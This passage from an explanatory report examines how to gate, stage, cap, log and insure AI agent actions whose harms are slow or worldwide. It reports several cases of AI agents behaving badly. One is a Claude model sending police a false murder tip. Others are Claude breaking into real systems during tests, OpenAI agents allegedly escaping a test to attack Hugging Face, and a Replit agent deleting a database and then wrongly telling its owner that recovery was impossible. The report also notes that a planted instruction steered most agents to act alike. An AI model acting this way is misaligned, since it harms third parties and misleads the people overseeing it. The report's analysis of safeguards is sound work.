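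In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. They changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's treasury, and ran the game with and without the change. Eleven models were asked to predict the difference. A perfect prediction would score 1, and predicting no effect would score 0. In the main setting, all 11 models scored below 0, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08.

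Most of the models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, so their forecasts reflected something about how the game works. But the forecasts overreacted, shifting about as much for sham changes as for real ones. A gate that relied on them would be much like one that used the useless forecast in the worked example, which stops harmless and harmful actions equally often.

Better predictions are possible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, and because the game involves chance, even a predictor with complete knowledge of its state would score only about 0.39. The 11 models didn't include the strongest ones available today. But with a game, researchers can check thousands of predictions against what happened and write a manual from hundreds of earlier games, which they can't do for a national election because it has no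 hundreds of earlier versions to learn from.

### Who may authorise an action that affects everyone

Even a good forecast doesn't settle who should act on it. Most gates leave the decision to the user, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. Suppose the user in the worked example gets the whole gain of 10 but bears only a tenth of the harm. Acting now is then worth 8.4 to the user and waiting to learn the truth is worth 8.28, so the user would act at once, even though for everyone taken together, waiting is worth almost seven times as much as acting.

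Users should not need permission for every action with wide reach. People already publish opinions and set prices without asking permission, and requiring official approval before an agent posts an opinion would censor its user. The user's approval seems sufficient when the agent does roughly what the user could have done alone. It is a much weaker justification when the agent holds a million conversations at once, because the effort this would take used to limit how much one person could affect everyone else.

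The agent's developer can set limits for every copy of a model and may notice patterns that no single user would see. But developers compete with one another and profit from the use of their models, and the people affected didn't choose them. Developers are therefore better placed to block an action than to declare it acceptable on everyone's behalf.

Requiring several parties to agree counters the unilateralist's curse, provided they judge independently. The parties also need different interests. Competing petrol stations, for example, could all approve the same pricing agent because they would all benefit from it.

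A public body has the best claim to speak for the people affected, and it can hear from them before it decides. But its authority usually stops at a national border, and it may have interests of its own, such as exploiting a security flaw before anyone repairs it. It is also too slow to review 100 actions a day. It would do better to set rules for a class of actions, such as a limit on how many voters one campaign's agents may contact, and leave individual decisions to others.

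Who should approve an action depends on who could be harmed and how quickly someone must decide. A software library's maintainers, together with a few large organisations that depend on it, can judge a change to its code. An independent group of experts can judge whether to publish an attack method, as the new review group of cryptographers might. The institutions that already make public rules should decide whether to change them.

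Whoever decides also needs a deadline and a default action in case they miss it. For a tested security fix, the default should usually be to release it, because attackers can exploit the flaw during the delay. For a working attack on encryption that people still use, the default should be to keep the method private and set a new date for the decision.

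## Limiting reach and detecting slow effects sooner

An operator who decides to go ahead can still shield some people from the action for a while and look for early signs of its effects on the others. Each precaution makes the other more useful, because slow effects are very hard to measure once everyone is affected.

### Releasing region by region

A regional release can use fewer stages than a typical software release, with one long wait. Suppose a government wants an agent to phone people with advice about saving for retirement. It draws lots to choose which of the country's 40 regions start now, and the others start nine months later. Without the draw, the keenest regions might go first, and any difference between the early and late regions could come from that keenness rather than the advice. The researchers who studied German petrol stations had to correct for this self-selection.

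After nine months, the government surveys people's confidence about money on a 100-point scale. Let $n_1$ regions start early and $n_2$ late, and let regional averages vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$. By the same standards as in the persuasion calculations, the smallest shift the survey could reliably detect is

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sigma_R\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

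The table assumes that $\sigma_R$ is 2 points and that the regions are equally large.

| Regions that start first | Share of people exposed | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 25% | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 50% | 1.8 points |

Starting with 10 regions instead of 20 exposes half as many people to a possible mistake and measures the effect almost as well. Surveying more people in each region wouldn't make the measurement much more precise. Events such as a factory closure affect a whole region, so each region counts as roughly one observation. Picking individuals at random would give a far more sensitive test, but people pass advice on to neighbours, who may be in the other group. A regional release keeps most of that sharing within one group.

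The method works only for actions that can start in one region, such as a phone campaign, a change in petrol prices or a local rule. A post on the open web is available everywhere at once.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take, or how many people it may reach, in a given time. If an agent reaches $r$ people a day and the first evidence of harm takes $D$ days to appear, it will have reached $rD$ people by then. To limit that number to 10,000, an operator could allow 240,000 people a day if harm showed within an hour, but only 37 a day if it took nine months. At 37 a day, reaching a million people would take 74 years. In practice, the operator would treat the low limit mainly as a very long canary release and raise it after nine months without evidence of harm.

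As with persuasion, the limit has to apply to the number of people reached as well as the number of messages, because an agent restricted to one post a year can still publish something that everyone reads.

### Irreversibility budgets

A rate limit resets every day or every hour. A cumulative cap keeps counting. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed one for military AI agents under the name "irreversibility budget". Each tool call $a$ gets a score $\iota(a)$ between 0, for something like reading a database, and 1, for something like transmitting an order to release a weapon. The software adds up the scores of all the calls so far:

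$$I(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\iota(a_j)$$

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask a human for a new authorisation. It must also show the calls it plans to make and what they would add to the total, so the commander can step in early. Under the rule as written, an agent whose total is 4.9 against a limit of 5 can still make a call that adds 1 before it stops.

The budget catches harm that builds up over many small steps, which a gate that checks each call separately would miss. But if 1,000 agents each have a budget of 1, together they can use 1,000 without any of them breaking a rule. Sahoo adds a second budget for the group. In his example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5 each, or 40 in total, but the group has to stop at 25. This works because the drones have one commander, but if the 1,000 agents belong to 1,000 companies, nobody is adding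 up their scores.

The score also can't exceed 1. Sahoo wants it to reflect how many people or things an action affects, but an irreversible email to one customer may already score close to 1, and a post that a billion people read can score at most 1. A group budget of 25 would allow 25 such posts.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) replaces the score with an estimate of the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery. The software the agents run on makes this estimate, so an agent can't understate it. Each estimate is deducted from a budget shared by all of one owner's agents, and the software blocks an action beforehand if its estimate exceeds what is left.

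To test the idea, Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate $250,000 of losses. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 and had its own rate limit. When a price alert gave them all a reason to buy at once, every purchase passed its own check, but losses reached 2.4 times the owner's tolerance. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the same tolerance. The shared account kept losses at about half the tolerance for every fleet size, because it counted each purchase as if it would turn out badly and most turned out better.

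He also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When losses became visible only after 50 time steps, the length of the whole buying rush, they ended at 2.2 times the limit. A circuit breaker whose information arrived nine months late would hardly limit losses at all, whereas the shared account acts before losses occur.

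This approach depends on setting the charges correctly. When the charges were half of what they should have been, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. In another test, the event that made all the agents buy also made the purchases harder to recover, cutting the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The agents exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the account still showed them within it. Such shared triggers seem realistic. In recorded runs from a public benchmark, Mohammadi found that a single planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

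Operators lack a reliable charge for slow, worldwide actions. Mohammadi's charge covers losses only up to a chosen horizon, so an action that does its harm in month nine uses none of the budget if the horizon is a month. The budget also refills periodically, and in one test the refills let through 72% of a campaign spread over three periods. An operator worried about month nine would need a horizon and a refill period of at least nine months, but agents that used up the budget in the first busy week would have little left for the rest of the year. This happened on a smaller scale in the simulation, where a buying rush left too little for ordinary purchases until the next refill.

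A budget across different companies would need an intermediary that all their agents have to use, such as a payment network, a stock exchange or the developer of a popular model. Exchanges already cap how large a position one trader may hold. But each intermediary would see only its own traffic and would be setting limits for its own customers.

### Holdouts and Google's advertising study

Online advertisers have worked harder than almost anyone else to measure slow effects, because their income depends on them. If Google shows more ads next to its search results, it earns more that day, but people may gradually learn to ignore the ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains how Google measured this.

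The learning effect is hard to measure by showing one group more ads for three months, keeping a control group on the usual number, and watching how the difference in clicks changes. The extra ads change how the first group clicks from the first day, and this immediate difference shifts with the season and with other changes to the system. The learning effect is much smaller and gets lost in those shifts.

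Google solved this by showing both groups the same ads again after the three months. If the groups still clicked at different rates, the cause had to be what they had got used to. This method gives no results until the end, so the researchers added another group. Every day they drew a fresh random set of users from a large pool, gave them the heavier ads for that day only, and compared them with the people who had been getting heavier ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day and differed only in what they had seen before.

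With this design, the researchers could watch people's habits as they changed. Across ten different changes to the ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, at a similar speed each time. This shift was mostly due to the quality of the ads people had seen. Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, even though a short test might well have favoured adding more (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015, *Focus on the Long-Term*).

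A chatbot developer could use the same design, giving one group of users a new model for six months and another group the same model for a single day. It could then compare how often each group acts on a wrong answer without checking it. Any difference would come from the months of use rather than from the model's answers that day.

### How much longer experiments change the answer

Three months may still be too short. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard on the internet radio service Pandora. They kept each listener in the same group for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. The group assigned the most ads heard 84% more ads per hour than the group assigned the fewest.

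In a randomized experiment, one extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2% by the last month. The effect was only about a third as large in the first month or two, and took 12 to 15 months to level off. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether, which takes time to show. Ordinary statistical comparisons, made without a random control group, wrongly suggested that more ads reduced paid subscriptions, while the experiment found that they increased them.

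Fitting a curve to the early months might not have helped either. If the effect had followed a simple exponential curve and reached a third of its final size after one month, it would have been 95% complete after about seven. An operator who trusted the curve would have stopped at least five months too soon.

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, adapted Google's design and found that the extra effect of getting used to more ads was much smaller than the immediate effect, whereas on Pandora it was about twice as large. However, the LinkedIn results cover only about three months, and most of the long-term effects were still changing then. The least active members changed the most, which is plausible, since they had seen the fewest ads and had the least chance to adjust.

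The longest of these experiments is Facebook's. Since 2013, the company has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, without telling them. With over three billion users, that is about 15 million people. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users with and without ads in 13 countries in 2022, and offered them real money to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount users required was about $32 for those without ads and $31 for those with ads, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

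The study reports no measurement from the early years, so it can't show whether the effect grew or shrank. Although nine years gave delayed effects time to appear, the study could still have missed a difference of less than about $3, or 10% of the value people put on Facebook.

Detecting a 0.1-point shift in opinion would take 980,000 people per group, but that is only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so the size of a holdout should not be a major obstacle. It is difficult to decide what the people in the holdout should get instead. If a developer left them on last year's model, the comparison would show only how the two models differ and would miss any slant they share.

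People in a holdout can also be influenced by friends who were exposed. If they pick up half of the effect this way, the measured difference is halved and the test needs four times as many people. For the lasting 1.9-point shift that AI persuaders achieved, that would mean about 11,000 people per group instead of 2,700. This indirect influence is large for political arguments but very small for ads, because few people discuss how many ads they saw.

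A comparison group has to go without the change being studied. That does no harm when the change is showing ads, but an operator who withholds a security fix from 1% of users for two years to study it puts them at risk.

### Surrogate measures

A good surrogate measure would remove most of the wait. Suppose an action changes some early measure by $a$, and each unit of that measure changes the later outcome by $b$. The action may also affect the outcome by an amount $c$ through routes that bypass the early measure. The total effect is

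$$ab + c$$

An operator who looks only at the early measure will predict $ab$, which is right only if $c$ is zero, meaning that the whole later effect occurs through the early measure. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice stated this requirement formally. Once researchers know a person's early result, also knowing whether that person received the treatment should not improve their prediction of the outcome.

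To test the condition, researchers need at least one experiment that recorded both the early result and the later outcome. They compare the later outcomes of treated and untreated people who had the same early result. If the treated people did worse, either the treatment harmed them in a way the early measure missed, or the two groups differed to begin with. Where the data exist, a better check is to see whether early effects predict late ones across many finished experiments.

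Google's model, which predicts long-term effects from early measures of ad quality, comes from this second approach. It worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads but not for changes to the page design, which Hohnhold and colleagues found much harder to model. They also had very little data, because each data point was a study that usually took three months. For effects that take nine months to appear, a team running four studies at a time would need almost four years to collect 20 data points.

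The best-known failure of an early measure comes from medicine. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether these drugs saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so the early measure had improved in every patient. Of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide, 63 died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The drugs also had a harmful effect on the heart, and in the formula's terms $c$ was negative and larger in magnitude than $ab$.

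To estimate lasting persuasion early, an operator might measure the opinion shift right after a conversation and scale it down. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about a seventh of AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. Applying that fraction to the human persuaders would have predicted a remaining effect of about 1 point, but the measured effect was 0.4. Those estimates are too imprecise to show that the rule failed, but relying on it for a new model with a different style of argument would be unwise.

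An early measure's usefulness also depends on what it is supposed to stand for. Facebook users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than those who didn't. A company that measured only time spent might have concluded that ads made Facebook clearly less valuable to users. The survey found no such drop in value, although it could have missed one of that size.

### Replacing the internet's root key

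Some changes can't start with a few users. One is replacing the key that secures DNS, the internet's system for looking up names. A security extension called DNSSEC lets a resolver check that an answer is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures up to a single key for the root zone, the top level of DNS. Every resolver fetches the same signed list of root keys, so ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, can't give a new signature to 1% of them first. If a resolver checks signatures but doesn't have the new key, its lookups fail.

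ICANN therefore spreads the change over time instead of over users. It first publishes the new key alongside the old one, which continues to sign. This step reaches the whole world but is nearly harmless, because nothing depends on the new key yet. A resolver that supports automatic updates starts to trust the new key after seeing it, properly signed, for 30 days. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes this rule from the standard. ICANN later switches to signing with the new key, and revokes the old one some time after that.

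The first replacement of the root key was due in October 2017. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes the signals that engineers collected in the months before it. A recent feature made a small share of resolvers report which root keys they trusted, but the reports were confusing. Some listed keys that had never been used for the root zone. Some resolvers seemed to have the new key one day and lack it the next, possibly because several machines shared an address.

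ICANN postponed the switch to the new key for a year. The signals were a poor surrogate measure, but they helped engineers find software developers who hadn't added the new key and operators who weren't ready. The switch took place on 11 October 2018 with only a few disruptions. Nobody can know whether it would have gone badly in 2017, but waiting was sensible. The old key was working and a year's delay did little harm, while a failure could have cut off users all over the world.

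The second replacement had a much longer overlap. ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the switch. Most of the reporting resolvers trusted it soon after the 30 days ended, and more than 95% did after about 500 days, following almost the same curve as the first time. About 3.5% still kept the original 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019, so a small group of machines evidently never gets much attention.

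ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. A resolver may keep the old list for up to two days, so some failures could appear only after a delay. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major disruption in the first days. It described an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, and the owner of a home router whose software had only the old key. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was investigating reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Until then, most resolvers trust both keys, and ICANN could go back to the old one if a serious problem appeared.

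Other worldwide changes can follow the same order of steps. The tax authority with the new invoice format could publish it a year early, count how many accounting programs can read it, and make it compulsory only when nearly all of them can. However, an overlap mainly protects against people being unprepared. ICANN knew in advance what a failure would look like and expected to see it within days. A year of counting compatible programs wouldn't reveal a costly flaw in the format itself.

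### Which tools suit which actions

| Kind of action | Limiting reach | Keeping a holdout | Measuring early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | Possible only before open publication, for example by telling a few experts first | Not possible on the open web | Readers' corrections reveal factual errors, but misuse may leave no early sign |
| Persuading very large numbers of people | A cap on how many people an agent contacts | Possible if the operator picks the contacts at random | The shift after a month, scaled down |
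| Changing open-source software | Possible for a company that controls its own updates, hardly for a volunteer maintainer | Users of older versions, who also miss security fixes | Crash reports, which miss hidden flaws |
| Acting on markets or institutions | One region at a time, if the law allows different treatment | Regions that start later | How fast sellers match price cuts, with no equivalent for trust in courts |

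Tools for limiting reach and detecting slow effects fit deliberate persuasion best, because the operator chooses whom to contact and can leave some people uncontacted as a holdout group. The operator would also have to want to measure the effects, and one whose campaign ends on election day gains nothing from learning about them the following summer. A rule requiring a holdout would therefore have to come from the developer or the law.

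Companies' own waiting periods already spread out the adoption of a new software release by weeks, but an average security flaw lasts for years. No company would keep some of its computers on an old version for four years to find out whether the new one contains such a flaw, so testing and searching the code are more useful than any kind of staggered adoption.

Whether software can be tried in a few places first depends on the market. A chain of petrol stations can introduce pricing software in ten towns and watch margins for a year. The owner of a trading agent can't do the same, because a share's price doesn't vary by region.

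None of these tools helps once someone has openly published a dangerous method, such as a working attack on encryption currently in use. Timed disclosure comes too late, and reaching 99% fewer readers doesn't reduce the harm by 99%, because one capable attacker is enough to cause it. A budget would have to forbid publication outright, and a holdout doesn't work when the attacker chooses the victims.

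The tools also fail when the harm comes from the combined effect of many owners' agents, as when thousands of companies and public offices each hand some of their decisions to agents. Each organization could run a careful trial of its own agent and find nothing wrong. Measuring the combined effect would require a region where no organization used agents for several years, and no single operator has the authority to impose that.

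## Repair, liability and compensation after the harm appears

If careful trials find nothing and harm appears a year later, someone still has to repair it or pay for it. Preparations for this must be in place before the harm appears. Someone must keep a record of what the agent did, which must lead to an operator the victims can still find, and someone must watch for the effect. Someone must also set money aside, unless the operator is rich and still in business when the harm appears.

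### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit sending forms.

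On 28 September, Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip that Claude had sent to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier. It told the police, who had not known about the tip, on 7 October. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had gone to spam without reaching detectives. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic representatives.

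Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip among several cases that it says had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair, but Anthropic was lucky that the tip went to spam, for reasons the police haven't explained. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned an innocent person who fitted the description.

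This was an easy case because it involved one action and one recipient, both sides had records, and the company came forward. Even so, 81 days passed before the police knew, and for almost all of that time no one at Anthropic had noticed.

### Keeping logs and searching them

Old logs can reveal incidents that the victims missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access. In one case, Claude published a software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

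Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an earlier search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August and found a fourth break-in, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This second search found no other cases as serious.

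If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have lost its record of the January case. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, for at least six months. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act focus on reporting by the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | What it requires | Time |
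|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keeping automatic logs | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 10 after a death and two if critical infrastructure fails |
| California's SB 53 | Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours |

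SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

The reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the false tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline. The 72 days before the discovery wouldn't have counted. A company that never searches its logs may never have anything to report. A rule that made developers search their logs within, say, 30 days of an agent acting on outside websites would have shortened the Philadelphia delay more than any reporting deadline.

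SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't have required a report about a false tip that hurt nobody. Infosecurity Magazine notes that OpenAI has called for developers to define standards for when to share "misalignment incidents". Public databases can collect cases that the law leaves out. The OECD's monitor labels events as incidents or hazards, and its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers laboratory findings that caused no harm outside the laboratory. But the monitor relies on news reports, so it can't include a slow harm that no journalist has noticed.

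Companies should keep logs for years when an agent's actions could have delayed effects. Short records of the time, tool, destination and model version need little storage. At one kilobyte per action, an agent that takes 100 actions a day would produce less than 200 megabytes of records in five years. Privacy is a better reason to delete logs, because full transcripts can contain medical details or business secrets. A company could delete the transcripts after a year and keep the short records for ten. It should also leave a sealed copy with someone else, in case it goes out of business.

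### Identifying the agent and its operator

A company's logs don't help a victim who doesn't know which company to ask. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions that links them to whoever is responsible. The simplest kind is a name the agent gives itself. In September 2026, a group called Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by agents that called themselves OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed the incident, but such a name doesn't prove who is responsible, because anyone can put OpenAI's name on a post.

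A digital signature is harder to fake. The company behind an agent publishes a public key at its own web address, and the agent's software signs each request with the matching private key. A website can check the signature and store it with whatever the agent submitted. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests this way since 2025, and engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force are working on a common standard. NIST began work on agent identity in early 2026.

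The signature identifies the company but not the customer who gave the instruction. To make the customer traceable, the company could attach a random number to each task and privately record which customer each number belongs to. A court could order the company to look up the number, much as police look up a car's number plate, while ordinary websites would learn nothing about the customer.

Signatures are still mostly voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make it clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to name its operator. People who run an open model on their own computer can leave the signature out. The public learned about the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh only because he came forward, and he did so anonymously. Websites could refuse forms from unsigned agents, though an agent can pretend to be a person. A signature is also lost when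 someone copies the text elsewhere.

### Why delay weakens liability

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. It encourages care in advance, but only to the extent that a firm expects to pay. Let $p$ be the chance that an action causes a harm of size $H$ after $T$ years. Let $s$ be the firm's chance of surviving each year and $r$ the yearly discount rate, which reflects the interest that money could earn in the meantime. The expected cost to the firm today is

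$$L = pH\left(\frac{s}{1+r}\right)^T$$

Take a harm of $100 million with a 1% chance of happening. The expected harm is $1 million. If the harm takes five years to appear, the discount rate is 5% and the firm has an 80% chance of surviving each year, then

$$L = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.784 \times 0.328 \approx 257{,}000$$

| Delay before the harm appears | Expected harm, discounted | Expected cost to the firm |
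|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One year | $952,000 | $762,000 |
| Five years | $784,000 | $257,000 |
| Ten years | $614,000 | $66,000 |

Discounting is reasonable here, because $784,000 invested at 5% would grow to $1 million in five years. The rest of the gap exists because a firm that has gone out of business pays no compensation. A $400,000 safety check that removed the risk would therefore be worth its cost to society as a whole, but not to the firm.

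An 80% yearly survival rate gives a firm a one-in-three chance of lasting five years, which is pessimistic for most firms. About half of new US businesses last that long, and using that rate would raise the firm's expected cost to $392,000, still slightly less than the cost of the check. But the calculation assumes that a surviving firm can pay in full. If it has only $20 million, its expected cost falls from $257,000 to about $51,000.

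Compensation through liability also depends on the victims winning in court. In most civil cases, they have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. Suppose 1,000 people a year lose their savings in a certain type of bad investment, and the number rises to 1,300 after agents spread misleading advice. The advice caused 300 of the losses, but the chance that it caused any particular one is about 23%. Without further evidence, all 1,300 people could lose their cases.

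Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proof. In 1980, California's Supreme Court heard a case brought by women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. They couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken decades earlier, so the court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market share. A similar rule could help when several developers' agents gave the same bad advice. But unlike the women, who could show that DES had made them ill, the investors can't show that the advice caused their losses.

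Legal time limits also make compensation harder to get. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, gives victims three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The final limit is ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Some software flaws stay hidden for longer than ten years. The directive does make defects easier to prove, because a court can presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence. But it covers only injuries, damaged property and lost private data, so it wouldn't help German drivers who paid a few cents too much for petrol.

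### Insurance and bonds

Insurance makes the firm pay while it still exists. If the firm must buy full cover before its agent may act, a fair premium for the five-year risk is $784,000 plus the insurer's costs, whether or not the firm later goes bankrupt. A lower premium for firms that do the $400,000 check would give them a good reason to do it.

A bond is money that the firm deposits and gets back if no harm appears within a fixed period, or a guarantee that it buys instead. Since 1977, US law has required coal mines to post bonds for restoring the land. This works well for mines because engineers can estimate the cost of filling a hole. The right amount would be harder to set for an agent's social effects, and a $100 million deposit would keep out almost every small firm, however careful.

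Insurance coverage for slow harm depends heavily on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the victim claims decades later. A claims-made policy covers only claims made while the policy is in force. Insurance for technology companies is usually claims-made, so coverage can end when the firm closes and stops paying premiums.

Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after a worker breathes in the fibres. Johns-Manville, the largest US asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the lawsuits it expected. A trust for its victims began paying in 1988, soon ran short, and now pays about 5% of a claim's assessed value. Many other victims got money because their employers or suppliers had bought occurrence policies long before, and the insurers still had to pay. But the research institute RAND estimated that only about 42%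 of the money spent on US asbestos claims up to 2002 reached the claimants. Most of the rest went to legal costs.

Insurers began to exclude asbestos from standard policies in the mid-1980s, and Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, partly because of asbestos. Insurers are wary of covering another slow harm because they paid for one they hadn't foreseen.

Some insurers are already excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. Specialists, including Munich Re and newer firms such as Armilla, do sell cover for AI errors, usually after assessing the system.

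Insurers worry most that many customers will make a claim at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 a year, and $130 million will almost always cover them. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Agent actions with worldwide reach and delayed consequences are likely to cause many losses at once, so private insurers will probably cover them only up to a low limit, and governments would have to cover the rest.

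### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and took part in the attack over two and a half days in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

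*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a whole community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case is at an early stage, and California has not yet proved its allegations.

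California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of related profits. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count far more violations, such as one for each misled customer, but the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

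A public nuisance claim suits widespread harm because the state doesn't have to prove each person's loss. It can also lead to a court order before the worst harm happens. But such a claim can take many years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, more than two decades after the US banned the paint from homes, and other California cities and counties joined the suit. They didn't have to show whose paint was on which wall. The last three companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

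The OpenAI suit came only four months after the attack, which OpenAI had announced on 21 July. Even a complete victory for California would do little to clarify liability for slow harm, because the court won't have to decide questions such as whether one company's chatbot caused a change in public opinion five years later.

### Preparing to absorb the harm

Resilience means preparing to absorb a harm, whatever its cause. It doesn't depend on finding the responsible firm, winning a lawsuit or even knowing that an AI agent was involved.

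Backups are the most familiar example, but they only help if they predate the mistake. If a company keeps 30 days of backups and discovers an error after nine months, every copy contains the error. An older copy would not contain it but would lack nine months of legitimate work. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends several database techniques, including a journal of every operation and logs whose entries can't be changed or deleted. With the journal, staff can restore the old copy and repeat every change except the agent's. They still have to check later changes that relied on the agent's error.

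The people doing the repair shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what happened or what can be recovered. Vanlightly describes a case in which an agent on the coding service Replit deleted a live database and told the database's owner that a rollback was impossible. The owner tried one anyway and recovered the data. In another case, Google's Gemini tried to create a folder, didn't detect that the command had failed, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them into the missing folder. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

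Alternative suppliers help only if they don't share the fault. A public office that uses two companies' agents to check benefit claims is no safer from a model's faults if both agents run on that model. Keeping a few experienced officials who can do the work by hand costs more, but they are less likely to make the same mistake as the agents and may notice it sooner.

Estonia showed in 2017 how quickly a country can replace a broken standard if it has prepared. On 30 August, researchers told the government that about 750,000 national identity cards had weak encryption keys. People used the cards for banking and signing contracts. The cards' chips also supported a second kind of encryption, so engineers could write an update that people could install from home. The government suspended the old certificates on 3 November, about nine weeks after the warning. The suspension protected even people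 who had ignored the update, but nobody can do the same for users of an open-source library who never install a fix.

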